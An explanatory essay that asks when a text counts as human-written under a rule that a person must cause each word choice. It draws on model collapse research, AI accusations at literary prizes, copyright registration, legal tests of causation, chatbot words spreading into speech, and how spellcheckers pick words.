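# Calling a text human-written because a person caused its words

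## The rule and the people who need to apply it

Human-written text is text whose words come from a person, not a machine. For most of the history of writing, nobody needed a more exact definition, because machines could copy words but hardly ever chose them. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, describes the old assumption as a covenant between writers and readers that there is a human mind behind any text.

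That assumption no longer holds now that language models exist. A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict, and so produce, the next piece of a text. A person gives it a prompt, which is an instruction or some material to work from, and it returns new text that may be far longer than the prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user can expect a poem that roughly fits that request, but the program determines the rhymes and the words of each line. Linguists could once treat any written text as evidence of human choices, but the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* reports that those who study changes in human usage now turn to conversational podcasts, which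 are more likely to be unscripted.

### The causal rule

The causal rule is one way to restore a clear meaning to "human-written". Under this rule, a text is human-written if a person caused each of its word choices. A word choice is whatever determines which word appears at a given place in the text.

The rule is appealing because it stays close to what people ordinarily mean by "she wrote it". Someone who says this of a letter is saying where its words came from, not how good they are. The rule therefore counts a person's misspelled shopping list as human-written, but not a graceful, comforting condolence note that a program composed.

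Style doesn't affect whether a text counts as human-written either, which matters because human and machine styles are mixing. The Reuters Institute describes research led by Hiromu Yakura, who found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more frequent in conversational podcasts and academic talks after the chatbot's release. A speaker who has picked up "delve" from machine prose and uses it spontaneously has still said it herself. A definition based on style would have to reclassify her words whenever machine habits spread further.

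### Two identical letters

Suppose Adam and Ben each send a judge a letter of remorse, and by chance the letters match word for word. Adam spent an evening writing and rewriting his. Ben typed a one-line prompt into a chatbot and copied out the answer.

The two letters are the same in everything the judge can learn by reading, such as length, vocabulary, grammar and how moving they are. The causal rule depends entirely on how the letters came to exist. Adam tried "ashamed" before he settled on "sorry", while Ben weighed neither word. Adam's letter meets the rule, and Ben's is the plainest example of a text that ought to fail it. Srivastava calls machine texts that pass for human ones "epistemic doppelgängers". A detector, a program that estimates from a finished text whether a language model produced it, must give the same answer for both letters.

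To apply the causal rule, one would have to know a text's production history, which is everything that happened in making it, including drafts, suggestions, edits, prompts and approvals. Srivastava proposes drawing this history as a graph, with points for people, models and documents and arrows for who contributed to what. In the example graph, a person writes one document alone, and that document later helps to train a model. The person and the model then produce another document together, and the model produces one by itself. The graph is useful but coarse for this purpose, because the rule applies word by word and an arrow from a person to a document shows only that she contributed to it, not which words she caused.

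### Collecting human text to train a model

The people who use the label most are those assembling a corpus, a collection of text for training a language model, who want only human writing in it. Most of the raw material comes from the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited, up from nearly zero before 2022, and that the share has lately grown by some 8 percentage points a year. It is lowest on the best-connected sites, at 11.6%, and highest among the small businesses and personal pages at the edge of the web, at 27.5%. "Generated or edited" includes both pages that nobody wrote and pages whose owners had a program tidy one paragraph, and a corpus builder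 who adopts the causal rule may want to treat those differently.

Some corpus builders avoid the problem by relying on a text's date instead of its production history. G-reen, for example, publishes a corpus of English pages from a late-2021 snapshot of Common Crawl and offers it as human-authored text from before 2022. Human authorship is a reasonable guess for pages that old, but the method doesn't help with anything written since.

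The best-known reason for wanting human text is a result from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024). The researchers trained a small language model on human-written articles, had it generate a replacement set of the same size, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. Performance fell, and over the generations the models increasingly produced the most likely sequences, along with some errors that the original model would never have made. The researchers named this model collapse.

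Much of the loss comes from sampling. A phrase that occurs once in a million sentences has roughly a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a million sentences. A model that learns only from that sample cannot recover the phrase, so every round loses a little more of the rare material. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original text in each round, the damage was minor.

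Later work has narrowed the worry considerably. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of web text and machine text. With large amounts of data, models trained on a mixture containing one-third web pages rephrased by a model reached the same score at predicting unseen text five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages gave no such speed-up, and training only on "textbooks" that a model had generated from scratch gave notably worse results. The best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%.

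These results are in tension with earlier work cited in *Position* (2026), a paper on what model collapse could do to communities with little written material. In that work, about 1% machine text was enough to disturb the way models improve with scale. Kang and colleagues saw no such harm from rephrased text, but they tested a single round of training rather than a chain of generations. Their largest models also had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading models have. The 2024 result is still a warning about careless recycling, but it doesn't show that machine text is harmful in every amount. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) interprets the earlier research in much the same way, saying that adding machine text naively may cause collapse, while selecting it carefully may make it beneficial.

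*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard precaution as continuing to anchor the corpus with real human data. The builder therefore needs a known quantity of human text more than a pure corpus, and wrong labels can change that quantity without the builder noticing. In the mixture of one-third machine text and two-thirds human text, if a quarter of the supposedly human part came from machines, the true mixture is half and half.

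Errors in the other direction also do harm. *Position* warns that automatic filters may throw out authentic but uncommon language, the material that model collapse destroys first.

There may be another reason to care about origin, unrelated to quality. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed a model to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase text on other subjects, and trained a second model on the paraphrases. The second model's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. It rose even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of the animal, and inspecting the content could not reveal the preference being passed on. If this happens in ordinary training, two texts with the same meaning can have different effects because of who or what worded them.

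Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this sort of transmission to LoRA, a method of adjusting an existing model by training a small set of added numbers. The effect may therefore not carry over to training a model from scratch on web text.

There is also reason to doubt that builders need to filter so carefully. In the experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), filtering web text seemed to stop mattering once the models had enough computing power. But the pages dated from before 2023 and probably held little machine text, so the paper leaves open whether a larger share would do harm.

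### Judging a prize and registering a copyright

A corpus builder can tolerate a modest error rate, but a prize jury has to be right about one story, and its label falls on a named person. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports that the Commonwealth Short Story Prize required entrants to confirm that their work was their own and that they had not created it with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). If the jury awards the prize to an AI-generated story, the money and reputation go to someone who broke the terms, and everyone who kept them loses out. The 2026 prize had 7,806 entries, according to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026). If the jury wrongly rejects a story as AI-generated, it marks an honest writer as a cheat.

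Clearing a writer of using AI doesn't necessarily repair the damage done by the accusation. In May 2026 readers accused Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Foundation's short story prize, of submitting a story written by AI. The foundation questioned the regional winners, reviewed their drafts and notes, and said it was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories. By then the magazine *Granta*, which had published the winners since 2012, had ended the partnership, according to The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review* (2026).

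It happened again that autumn, when *The Atlantic* reported that a detector had marked nearly all of Simbarashe Kundizeza's "The Blue Fighter", winner of the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing, as machine-generated. The Caine Prize reviewed his drafts, found no evidence that he had used generative AI and let the award stand. Kundizeza said of the affair, "It was not necessary in the first place" (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). By then, the accusation had set off a debate on social media about whether critics were unfairly singling out Black authors.

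A copyright examiner at the U.S. Copyright Office may have to answer the question separately for each part of a text, because the office registers only the human-authored parts of a work. Its legal test for human authorship is similar to the causal rule but not identical. The office receives roughly half a million applications a year, and the examiner starts with little information about how each text was made. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Registration of Works with AI Transcript* assures applicants that a simple statement about AI material is enough, and that the examiner will write back if she needs more.

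If the examiner mistakes machine text for human text, the office registers a claim to words that no person authored. The applicant may end up worse off, since the office can cancel a registration when it learns that essential information was missing, as the National Law Review explains. The opposite mistake denies a writer registration of her own work.

### Five test cases

Adam's and Ben's letters are easy cases because each has a single source, which disputed texts seldom have. Nazir has said that a chronic health condition keeps him from sitting at a desk for long, so he dictates almost everything to his phone and then edits lightly on the keyboard, according to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir's AI-suspected story 'The Serpent in the Grove'* (2026). A machine turned his speech into text, but nobody would call the words the machine's for that reason alone. The novelist Mia Ballard, whose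 publisher withdrew *Shy Girl* after similar accusations of AI use, said that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the book had used generative AI, according to The Telegraph India's *To be, or not to be*.

The public already has intuitions about mixed cases. In a survey on AI and the news that the Reuters Institute cites, 55% of respondents were comfortable with AI helping with spelling, and only a third with AI writing the text of an article. The causal rule should either explain that gap or give a reason to override it. Five familiar kinds of help put it to the test:

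- A spellchecker changes "recieve" to "receive". The writer had already settled on the word, so the case tests whether correcting a word's form counts as choosing the word, and what follows when the program substitutes a different word by mistake.
- A predictive keyboard offers three candidates for the next word and the writer taps one. Here the program puts the word forward, meaning that it is the first to produce the word as a candidate for that place. The case tests whether picking from a short menu is enough to cause a word that the writer might never have thought of.
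- A grammar tool rewrites a sentence and the writer clicks to accept. She approves the new words, in the sense that she lets them stand when she could have refused them. At issue is whether approval amounts to causing, especially when one click covers fifteen words.
- An editor replaces some of the writer's phrases with her own. With no machine involved, the case tests whom "a person" in the rule refers to, and whether several people can cause different words of one text.
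- A ghostwriter composes a memoir that a politician publishes under his own name. The politician is the named author, the person whose name the text carries. The case tests whether "human-written" and "written by the named author" are the same claim.

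## What it means for a person to cause a word

Settling the five test cases requires first deciding what "caused" means in the causal rule. Courts have long needed an exact meaning for the word because they must decide whether one person's act caused another's injury. *Causing Copyright* (Balganesh, 2017) applies two of the courts' tests to creative works.

### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, something is a cause of a result if the result would not have happened without it. One first specifies the result, for example that "meet" is the fifth word of a sentence. One then imagines the same situation without one particular act and works out what would have followed. If "meet" would still be the fifth word, the act was not a cause.

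Balganesh's main example is the "monkey selfie". David Slater, a wildlife photographer, had followed a group of macaques in Indonesia for several days. He put his camera on a tripod, set it to focus automatically and moved away, hoping the monkeys would come close. One of them pressed the buttons and took a picture of itself. The picture would not exist without Slater's camera and settings, so he is a but-for cause of it, even though the monkey took it.

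In the opposite case, the owner of a private beach cleans the sand regularly and one morning finds a beautiful pattern that the waves left. The waves would have made the pattern without him, so he is not a cause of it.

The test concerns one particular work, whether or not somebody else has produced an identical one. This helps with Adam's and Ben's matching letters of remorse, because the letter Adam sent would not exist without him, even if identical letters did.

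One problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* raises for the but-for test is that it is often unclear what to imagine in place of the missing act. If someone destroys a ship's life preserver and a sailor later drowns, we have to guess whether anybody would have thrown it to him in time. The same problem arises in writing. If a keyboard had not offered the word "meet", the writer might have typed "gather", typed "meet" anyway, or rephrased the whole sentence, and she may not know which.

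The test also counts far too many things as causes. Oxygen in the air over England and Henry VIII's obesity were probably both necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but few people would call either a cause of it. Under this test, the causes of a sentence would include the electricity supply and the writer's grandparents.

Describing the result in more detail makes this problem worse, because more things then count as causes. If the result is that "meet" appeared on a certain screen at 9:14, then a phone call that delayed the writer by a minute is one of its causes. The causal rule should therefore define the result only as this word being in this place in the text.

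### The NESS test

The but-for test can also exclude real causes. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have burned down. The house would still have burned if one of the fires had been absent, so by the but-for test neither fire caused the damage. Something similar can happen in a shared document. Two co-authors replace "changed" with "revised" at the same moment, and the software merges their edits. If only one of them had made the edit, the word would still be "revised".

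Legal theorists developed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", for such cases. To apply it, one picks out a group of conditions that actually held, including the candidate cause, and that together were enough to produce the result. One then removes the candidate. If the remaining conditions are not enough, the candidate is a cause.

In the house example, one such group contains the first fire, the dry timber and the absence of firefighters, but not the second fire. The first fire is necessary to that group. The second fire is necessary to a matching group that leaves out the first, so both fires are causes.

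The NESS test also handles cases where one cause takes effect before another can. In Balganesh's example, a victim swallows a lethal dose of poison, but somebody else shoots him dead before it can work. Under the NESS test, the shot is a cause of death and the poison is not, because the poison never completed a set of conditions that killed him. The but-for test wrongly excludes the shot, because the victim would have died without it. Such cases are common when people write with software, which often supplies a word just before the writer would have typed it.

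Balganesh imagines two artists painting one canvas together until nobody can tell their contributions apart. We can't say whether the painting would have come about with only one of them, so the but-for test might rule out both as causes. One could object that this exact painting needed both artists. Under the NESS test, each artist is a cause because their work was necessary to the set of contributions that actually produced the painting, and nobody has to guess what either would have painted alone.

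The size of a person's contribution doesn't affect whether they are a cause of the work. If one artist painted nearly everything and another added a single line, both are causes of the painting. Balganesh accepts this and suggests that courts address the inequality elsewhere, such as when they divide ownership. If a second artist copies and reworks the first one's picture, he considers both to be causes of the new picture.

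Under the NESS test, many people can therefore be causes of a single word. If an editor replaces "changed" with "revised", she is a cause of "revised". So is the writer, because without his sentence there would have been no place for the word, and so is the manager who asked for the sentence. The causal rule requires only that some person caused each word, so if all these people count, almost no text can fail it. Balganesh narrows the group with a second, evaluative step, but that step concerns who deserves to be the author, which is a separate question from who caused the word.

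### The one-line prompt

Suppose Ben typed "Write a letter of remorse to a judge for stealing a bicycle". Without that prompt there would have been no letter, so he is a but-for cause of every word in it. He is also a cause under the NESS test, because the prompt, the model and the random element in how the model picks words were together enough to produce the letter, while the model and the random element would not have been enough without the prompt. If this is all that causing a word involves, Ben's letter is as human-written as Adam's, and the rule fails in what ought to be the most obvious case.

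The law sometimes discounts an earlier cause because of what someone did later. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) discusses an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. One man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken. Just as the flames are about to die, a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. We say that the second man, not the first, caused the forest fire.

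Under the legal doctrine, the chatbot does not count as the man with the petrol. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later act must be the voluntary act of a responsible human being, and the first person must not have supplied the motive for it. The chatbot is not a human being, and it produced the letter because Ben asked for one.

A better reply is to look more closely at what we want explained. Lipton points out that many "why" questions contain a hidden "rather than". Someone might say he went to see *Candide* last night because he was in the mood for a musical. His friend may reply, "Yes, but why *Candide* rather than *Anything Goes*?" Both are musicals, so his mood explains why he saw a musical but not why he saw *Candide* in particular. To explain a contrast like this, a cause has to mark a difference between what happened and the alternative.

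Ben's prompt explains why the judge received a letter of remorse rather than some other text or nothing at all. It doesn't explain why the letter says "sorry" rather than "ashamed", since both words fit the request equally well. Adam weighed the two words when he wrote his letter, and that explains the one he used.

Some philosophers treat this contrast as part of causation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) describes the standard view, on which causation relates a cause *c* to an effect *e*. The fullest contrastive view adds an alternative to each, so that "*c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**". Roughly, such a statement is true if *e\** would have happened had *c\** happened. Jonathan Schaffer, who defends this view, argues in *Contrastive causation in the law* (2010) that courts already rely on it implicitly, because they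 compare the plaintiff's harm with a specific outcome in which the plaintiff would have been better off.

With the alternatives written out, two claims about Ben come apart:

- Sending the prompt rather than nothing caused a letter rather than no letter. This is true.
- Sending the prompt rather than nothing caused "sorry" rather than "ashamed". This is false, because if Ben had sent nothing, the letter would not have said "ashamed" either.

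Different aspects of one piece of language can have different causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who would have said "hello" anyway but says it loudly because he is tense. Similarly, Ben can cause his letter's subject without causing its wording.

A defender of the loose reading could answer that Ben is still a cause of "sorry", just not a very informative one. Philosophers disagree about whether every causal claim contains a hidden contrast, but the causal rule contains one either way. It requires a person to have caused each word *choice*, and choosing a word means choosing it over others.

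The contrastive reply doesn't rule out every prompt, though. Ben's letter says "bicycle" rather than "car" because of his prompt. A longer prompt would determine more of the words, and one that dictated the whole letter would determine nearly all of them.

The result therefore depends on which alternatives we consider. For a rule about word choice, the sensible alternatives are other words that would have fitted in the same place, and sometimes there are hardly any. English more or less requires "on" before "Thursday" in "we meet on Thursday", and no writer deliberates about it. The writer still supplies the word from her own knowledge of the language, so causing a word cannot require consciously weighing it against others. If it did, most human speech would fail the rule.

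### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose that Clara is writing a notice on her phone. The finished notice has twelve words:

> The committee will definitely meet on Thursday to discuss the revised budget.

She typed "The committee" and was about to type "will" when the keyboard suggested it, so she tapped it. She typed "definately", and the phone corrected the spelling. She would have typed "gather" next, but the keyboard suggested "meet" and she tapped that. She finished with "on Thursday to talk about the changed budget". A grammar tool suggested "discuss" for "talk about", and she accepted. Her colleague Omar then read the notice and replaced "changed" with "revised", and she kept the change.

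There are at least four defensible counts of how many of the twelve words a person caused, each based on a different reading of the rule.

| A word passes if... | Words that pass | Words that fail |
|---|---|---|
| the writer was the first to put it forward | 8 | "will", "meet", "discuss", "revised" |
| any person was the first to put it forward | 9 | "will", "meet", "discuss" |
| it would have stood without the machines | 10 | "meet", "discuss" |
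| a person approved it | 12 | none |

The rule covers each word choice, so the sentence fails if any one choice fails. Clara's notice is human-written only if approval counts as causing the words.

The first two readings disagree about "revised", which came from Omar. His word passes only if "a person" can mean anybody, not just the writer. This disagreement doesn't depend on machines and would have arisen in any newspaper office a century ago.

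The second and third readings give different answers about "will", as do the two legal tests. The keyboard suggested the word just before Clara would have typed it, much as the gunshot killed before the poison could. The suggestion is a cause of "will" under the NESS test, because the suggestion and her tap actually put the word there, but not under the but-for test, because the word would have been there without the suggestion.

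The third reading fits best with the contrastive reply. The text has "meet" rather than "gather" because of the keyboard's suggestion, and "discuss" rather than "talk about" because of the grammar tool. No machine caused it to have "will" rather than some other word, since Clara had already chosen "will".

This reading is also the hardest to apply. Without the machines, the notice would have said "The committee will definately gather on Thursday to talk about the revised budget". That version has thirteen words, so the two versions no longer match word for word by position. We get a count of ten only if we treat "definately" and "definitely" as the same word. We also have to know that Clara would have typed "gather", and perhaps only she can tell us.

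The third reading also needs a restriction. Without a chatbot, Ben might have written to the judge himself, and some of his words would probably have matched the chatbot's. It would be strange to credit him with those words because of a letter he never wrote. He should get credit only for words he had settled on, as Clara had settled on "will".

With that restriction, the first three readings distinguish Adam from Ben. Every word of Adam's letter passes, while Ben proposed no word for its place in the letter and had settled on hardly any. The fourth reading does not distinguish them, because if Ben reads the chatbot's letter and changes nothing, he has approved all of it and his letter passes too. That is a strong reason not to define human-written text by approval.

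Different users may still want different readings. A prize jury that requires entrants to submit their own work needs something like the first, because the second would admit a story that the entrant's brother wrote. Someone building a corpus to capture how people choose words doesn't mind whether a word was Clara's or Omar's, but loses something when "gather" becomes "meet". Only the third reading reflects that loss. An editor who only wants somebody to answer for every word in print can use the fourth.

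### How far back to trace

All four readings start the history of the notice when Clara starts writing, but its causes go back much further. Balganesh draws on the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill's point that a sequence of causes can be unending, so the purpose of an inquiry has to determine which cause we pick out. In a murder investigation, saying that poison caused the death is true but insufficient. The detective continues until she finds the person who administered it, but she doesn't go on to the poisoner's parents, although the murder would not have happened without them.

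The stopping point matters for the causal rule because a writer may freely choose a word she learned from a chatbot. There is now a good deal of evidence that people pick up words from chatbots, though some of it is weaker than it looks.

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, first identified which words a chatbot overuses. He took up to 100,000 sentences per language from news articles of 2020 and 2021, gave the first half of each sentence to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, and compared its endings with the journalists'. Within the twelve-word stretch he compared, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's English endings and in 16 of the journalists'. Verbs meaning "emphasize" were overused in 24 of the 34 languages.

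He then looked at real news writing before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the 20 most overused words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages. Across all 34, their use rose by an average of 15.1%, while the use of words that the model and the journalists had used about equally fell by 4.5%.

Those figures combine two different cases. A journalist may have pasted in a chatbot's sentence, or she may have typed "emphasize" herself after seeing it everywhere. She put the word forward only in the second case. Speech can help separate the two, because nobody can paste a sentence into a live conversation. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that words typical of language models had become more frequent in both machine-learning conference talks and paper abstracts. But speakers often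 read such talks from a script, which a chatbot may have written.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, therefore studied unscripted conversation. They collected 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Of 20 words that earlier research had linked to chatbots, 14 became more common and six became less common. The change was statistically significant for five of the words that rose and two of those that fell. Synonyms of these words showed no overall trend.

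"Delve", the most notorious chatbot word, rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, which could be chance in a sample of this size. "Align" was one of the words that increased significantly, and the researchers suspect that this partly reflects discussion of aligning AI with human values.

The bigger problem with these before-and-after comparisons is that they have no counterfactual. Many of these words were already becoming more popular before 2022 and might have kept rising without chatbots. The comparisons therefore cannot answer the but-for question of what people would have said if ChatGPT had never appeared.

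Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tried to estimate how people would have spoken without ChatGPT. Their study, which they have since enlarged, covers 824,634 podcast episodes that they screened for spontaneous speech. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they took words that it neither favours nor avoids and blended them so that the blend's popularity matched the favoured word's before ChatGPT's release. The blend's popularity after the release is their estimate of how popular the favoured word would have been without ChatGPT.

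On science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Anderson and colleagues measured a similar rise in their smaller sample, although the two studies count differently. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 increased. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis as though ChatGPT had come out in various earlier months, which makes a gradual trend in the language a less likely explanation.

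Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the level that the blend predicted, by 15% on science and technology podcasts. By then the word had become famous as a sign of machine writing, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it. OpenAI's newer models had also largely stopped overusing it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed at their higher levels.

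The same researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 individuals played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because the researchers assigned the synonyms at random, the difference must be due to the chatbot.

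This is good evidence that chatbots can put words into people's vocabularies, at least for a few minutes, and fairly good evidence that they have done so across a population of podcast speakers. It is much weaker evidence about any particular speaker. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the blend of comparison words may also have shifted under ChatGPT's influence. Anderson and colleagues say that to go further, researchers would have to follow individual speakers over time and record how much machine text each had encountered. Juzek told the Reuters Institute that "causality is really hard to show". Nobody could establish that a given podcast guest said "delve" because of a chatbot, but the causal rule applies to single words in single texts.

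Even if we could establish this, the chain of causes would not end at the chatbot. In research described by the Reuters Institute, Juzek and his colleague Zina Ward suspect that models overuse certain words because of the stage of training in which people compare a model's answers and pick the better one. People they recruited to make similar comparisons tended to prefer answers containing those words. So "delve" may have passed from human raters to a model, and from the model to a podcast guest. The raters were themselves influenced by the books they read and the teachers who taught them.

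Under the causal rule, we should trace a word back only to whoever or whatever selected it for its place in the text, not to what formed the selector's habits. If we traced words further back, no text would count as written by its named author, because everyone learns nearly all of their words from someone else. Every machine text would also count as human-written, because models are trained on human writing.

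On this approach, a chatbot that taught somebody the word "meticulous" is like a schoolteacher who taught it to her. We don't say that a teacher wrote part of a former pupil's novel, even if the pupil would never have learned the word otherwise. In the experiment with the mugs and cups, the effect was about as large as what other researchers have found when people talk to each other.

A corpus builder may find this answer unsatisfying. Yakura and colleagues warn that human language has begun to absorb the habits of language models, so it can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training them. If they are right, a corpus in which every word passes the causal rule will still contain some machine influence, because the rule identifies only who chose the words, not whether machines had influenced that person.

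Learning a word and receiving one can be hard to distinguish. Suppose Clara asks a chatbot for a better word than "changed" in her notice, reads "revised", closes the window and types "revised" from memory. She typed the word herself, but the chatbot had already suggested it for that place in the notice, so it fails the first two readings. If she had picked up "revised" from a chatbot a week earlier, while asking about something else, the word would be hers. The words of the participants in the experiment are also their own, because the chatbot had never described the pictures they were describing.

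## Judging text corrected by a spellchecker

When Clara's phone changed "definately" to "definitely", it altered one letter of a word she had already decided to use. Few people would call her notice less human-written because of that. But the same software sometimes substitutes a word the writer didn't mean, and it produces good and bad corrections in the same way.

### How a spellchecker picks a word

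A classic spellchecker finds a typed string that isn't in its dictionary, such as "definately". It then lists real words with similar spellings and picks the one the writer most probably meant.

Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, describe an early program of this kind. They assume that typists know which words they want, but that errors creep in on the way to the keyboard. Given a typed string *t*, their program looks for the word *c* with the highest value of

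*P*(*c*) × *P*(*t* | *c*)

*P*(*c*) is the probability of the word *c*, which is high for common words. *P*(*t* | *c*) is the probability that somebody who means *c* will type *t*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a writer who typed *t* meant *c* is the product of these two probabilities divided by the overall probability of *t*. The overall probability of *t* is the same for every candidate, so the program doesn't need to calculate it.

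With some made-up but plausible figures, the calculation for "definately" looks like this:

| Candidate | Probability of the word | Probability of typing "definately" for it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| definitely | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| defiantly | 0.000005 | 0.0001 | 0.0000000005 |

If someone types "definately", they are 200 times as likely to have meant "definitely" as "defiantly". "Definitely" is a much more common word, and typing "a" for "i" is a more likely mistake than the two changes that would turn "defiantly" into "definately".

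The simplest programs wouldn't list "defiantly" here, because they consider only words one change away from the typed string. That limit can also exclude the intended word. The misspelling "definantly" is one letter away from "defiantly" but three changes away from "definitely". *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, an essay on relying too much on spellcheckers, mentions a checker that offers only "defiantly" for "definantly", which may be why people online call Lincoln "defiantly" the best president.

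Context helps a spellchecker a great deal in choosing the right word. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through the typo "acress", using word counts from a large collection of English and error counts from earlier research. Without the surrounding words, "across" scores slightly higher than "actress", 2.8 to 2.7. But the writer was describing a "versatile acress whose" talents had made her name, and "actress" is 210 times as probable as "across" between "versatile" and "whose".

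Keyboards now use language models to take context into account. Apple added a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots, to autocorrect in iOS 17, its 2023 phone software, so that it could use the whole sentence to correct a word. An Apple spokeswoman said that autocorrect in iOS 26.4 still ran on models from 2024, according to Mint's *Everyone hates iPhone autocorrect. An update fixes one of the biggest problems*. iOS 27 added automatic proofreading, which shows spelling and grammar suggestions as people type (MacRumors, *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27*, 2026). Word processors have moved in the same direction, and Google says that machine learning powers the spelling suggestions in Google Docs.

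On a phone, the writer may not even supply definite letters. *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's phone keyboard starts from the points where a finger touched the screen. It scores each candidate word on how well it fits those points and the words before it. These are the two factors of the classic formula, except that a small neural network has replaced stored counts of word sequences. Without such help, typists on small screens get about 8% to 9% of letters wrong. If those errors were independent, a ten-letter word like "definitely" would come out right only about four times in ten. Typing on a phone is a little like Nazir's dictation, because a machine turns a rough signal into words.

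### Three kinds of correction

Sometimes a program only flags an error, and the writer fixes it. If Clara had seen a red line under "definately" and retyped the word, it would clearly be hers. If she hadn't known the right spelling and had clicked on the suggested one, the word would still be hers, because the program would have supplied only the spelling.

In Clara's actual case, the phone silently corrected her spelling of the word she intended. The notice contains "definitely" rather than "certainly" because of Clara, and rather than "definately" because of the phone. The causal rule is about the choice between words, so "definitely" passes.

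A silent change to a different word is judged differently. When the *Wall Street Journal* columnist whose article Mint carried typed "Tour is great" on an iPhone, the phone changed it to "Your is great". No person put "Your" forward, so it fails every reading of the rule except the one that counts approval.

People call this kind of mistake the Cupertino effect, although in the original cases the spellchecker suggested the wrong word and didn't insert it silently. Oxford University Press's *When Spellcheckers Attack* (2007) explains that some older spellcheckers knew "co-operation" only with a hyphen. When someone typed "cooperation", the first suggestion was "Cupertino", a city in California, and inattentive writers accepted it. A German NATO officer's words appeared as "The Cupertino with our Italian comrades proved to be very fruitful". Writers who accepted the suggestion at least had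 a chance to look at the word, but they didn't choose it any more than the columnist chose "Your".

Under a strict reading of the causal rule, a single word substituted by a spellchecker stops the whole text from being human-written. That is too harsh for most purposes. In a California lawyer's brief, a spellchecker changed the Latin phrase "sua sponte" to "sea sponge". A prize jury that found the same mistake in a story should treat it like a printer's error and count the story as the writer's, even though that phrase isn't. The relaxed rule would require a person to have caused every word apart from errors of this kind.

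### Does the machine settle only the letters?

People usually defend spellcheckers by saying that the writer chooses the word and the machine just fixes the letters. Mealey, in *Autocomplete is enough of a miracle*, describes spellcheck as predicting the word you meant from the letters you typed, so that you no longer have to know how to spell a word to use it. Church and Gale build the same idea into their mathematics by assuming that typists know which words they want. The defence works well for "definately", but less well in other cases.

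When a spellchecker corrects a homophone, a word that sounds like another, it also determines which word appears, because only the spelling distinguishes the two on the page. KTVZ's *The iPhone’s ducking autocorrect problem finally gets fixed* reports that the iOS 17 keyboard can change "your" to "you're" once the rest of the sentence shows that the writer used the wrong one. Jurafsky and Martin cite studies in which 25% to 40% of spelling errors were valid English words, though many were typing slips, such as "lave" for "leave", rather than confused homophones.

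The defence can still hold if we identify a word by what the writer meant instead of what she typed. Someone who types "your late" means "you are late", and the correction gives her the word she would have said aloud. The case is less clear for a writer who has never learned that "complement" and "compliment" are different words. She knew the sound and the meaning she wanted, which is probably enough, but she hadn't chosen between the two words.

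Rare words are a more serious problem, because the formula favours common ones. Suppose a Yorkshire writer types "I did nowt", meaning "I did nothing", and the program changes it to "I did not". The new sentence is grammatical but means something else. The defence fails here because the program replaced a word the writer had chosen.

Jurafsky and Martin show how a spellchecker can replace a rare word that the writer meant to type. When someone types "two of thew", the program has to choose between "the" and "thew", an old word for muscular strength. If its designers assume that people get one word in 20 wrong, "the" comes out about 35 times as likely as "thew". But Church and Gale report only about 500 typos per million words from the Associated Press, or one in 2,000. At that rate, "thew" comes out about three times as likely as "the". So whether the program keeps a rare word depends partly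 on how often its designers assume writers make mistakes.

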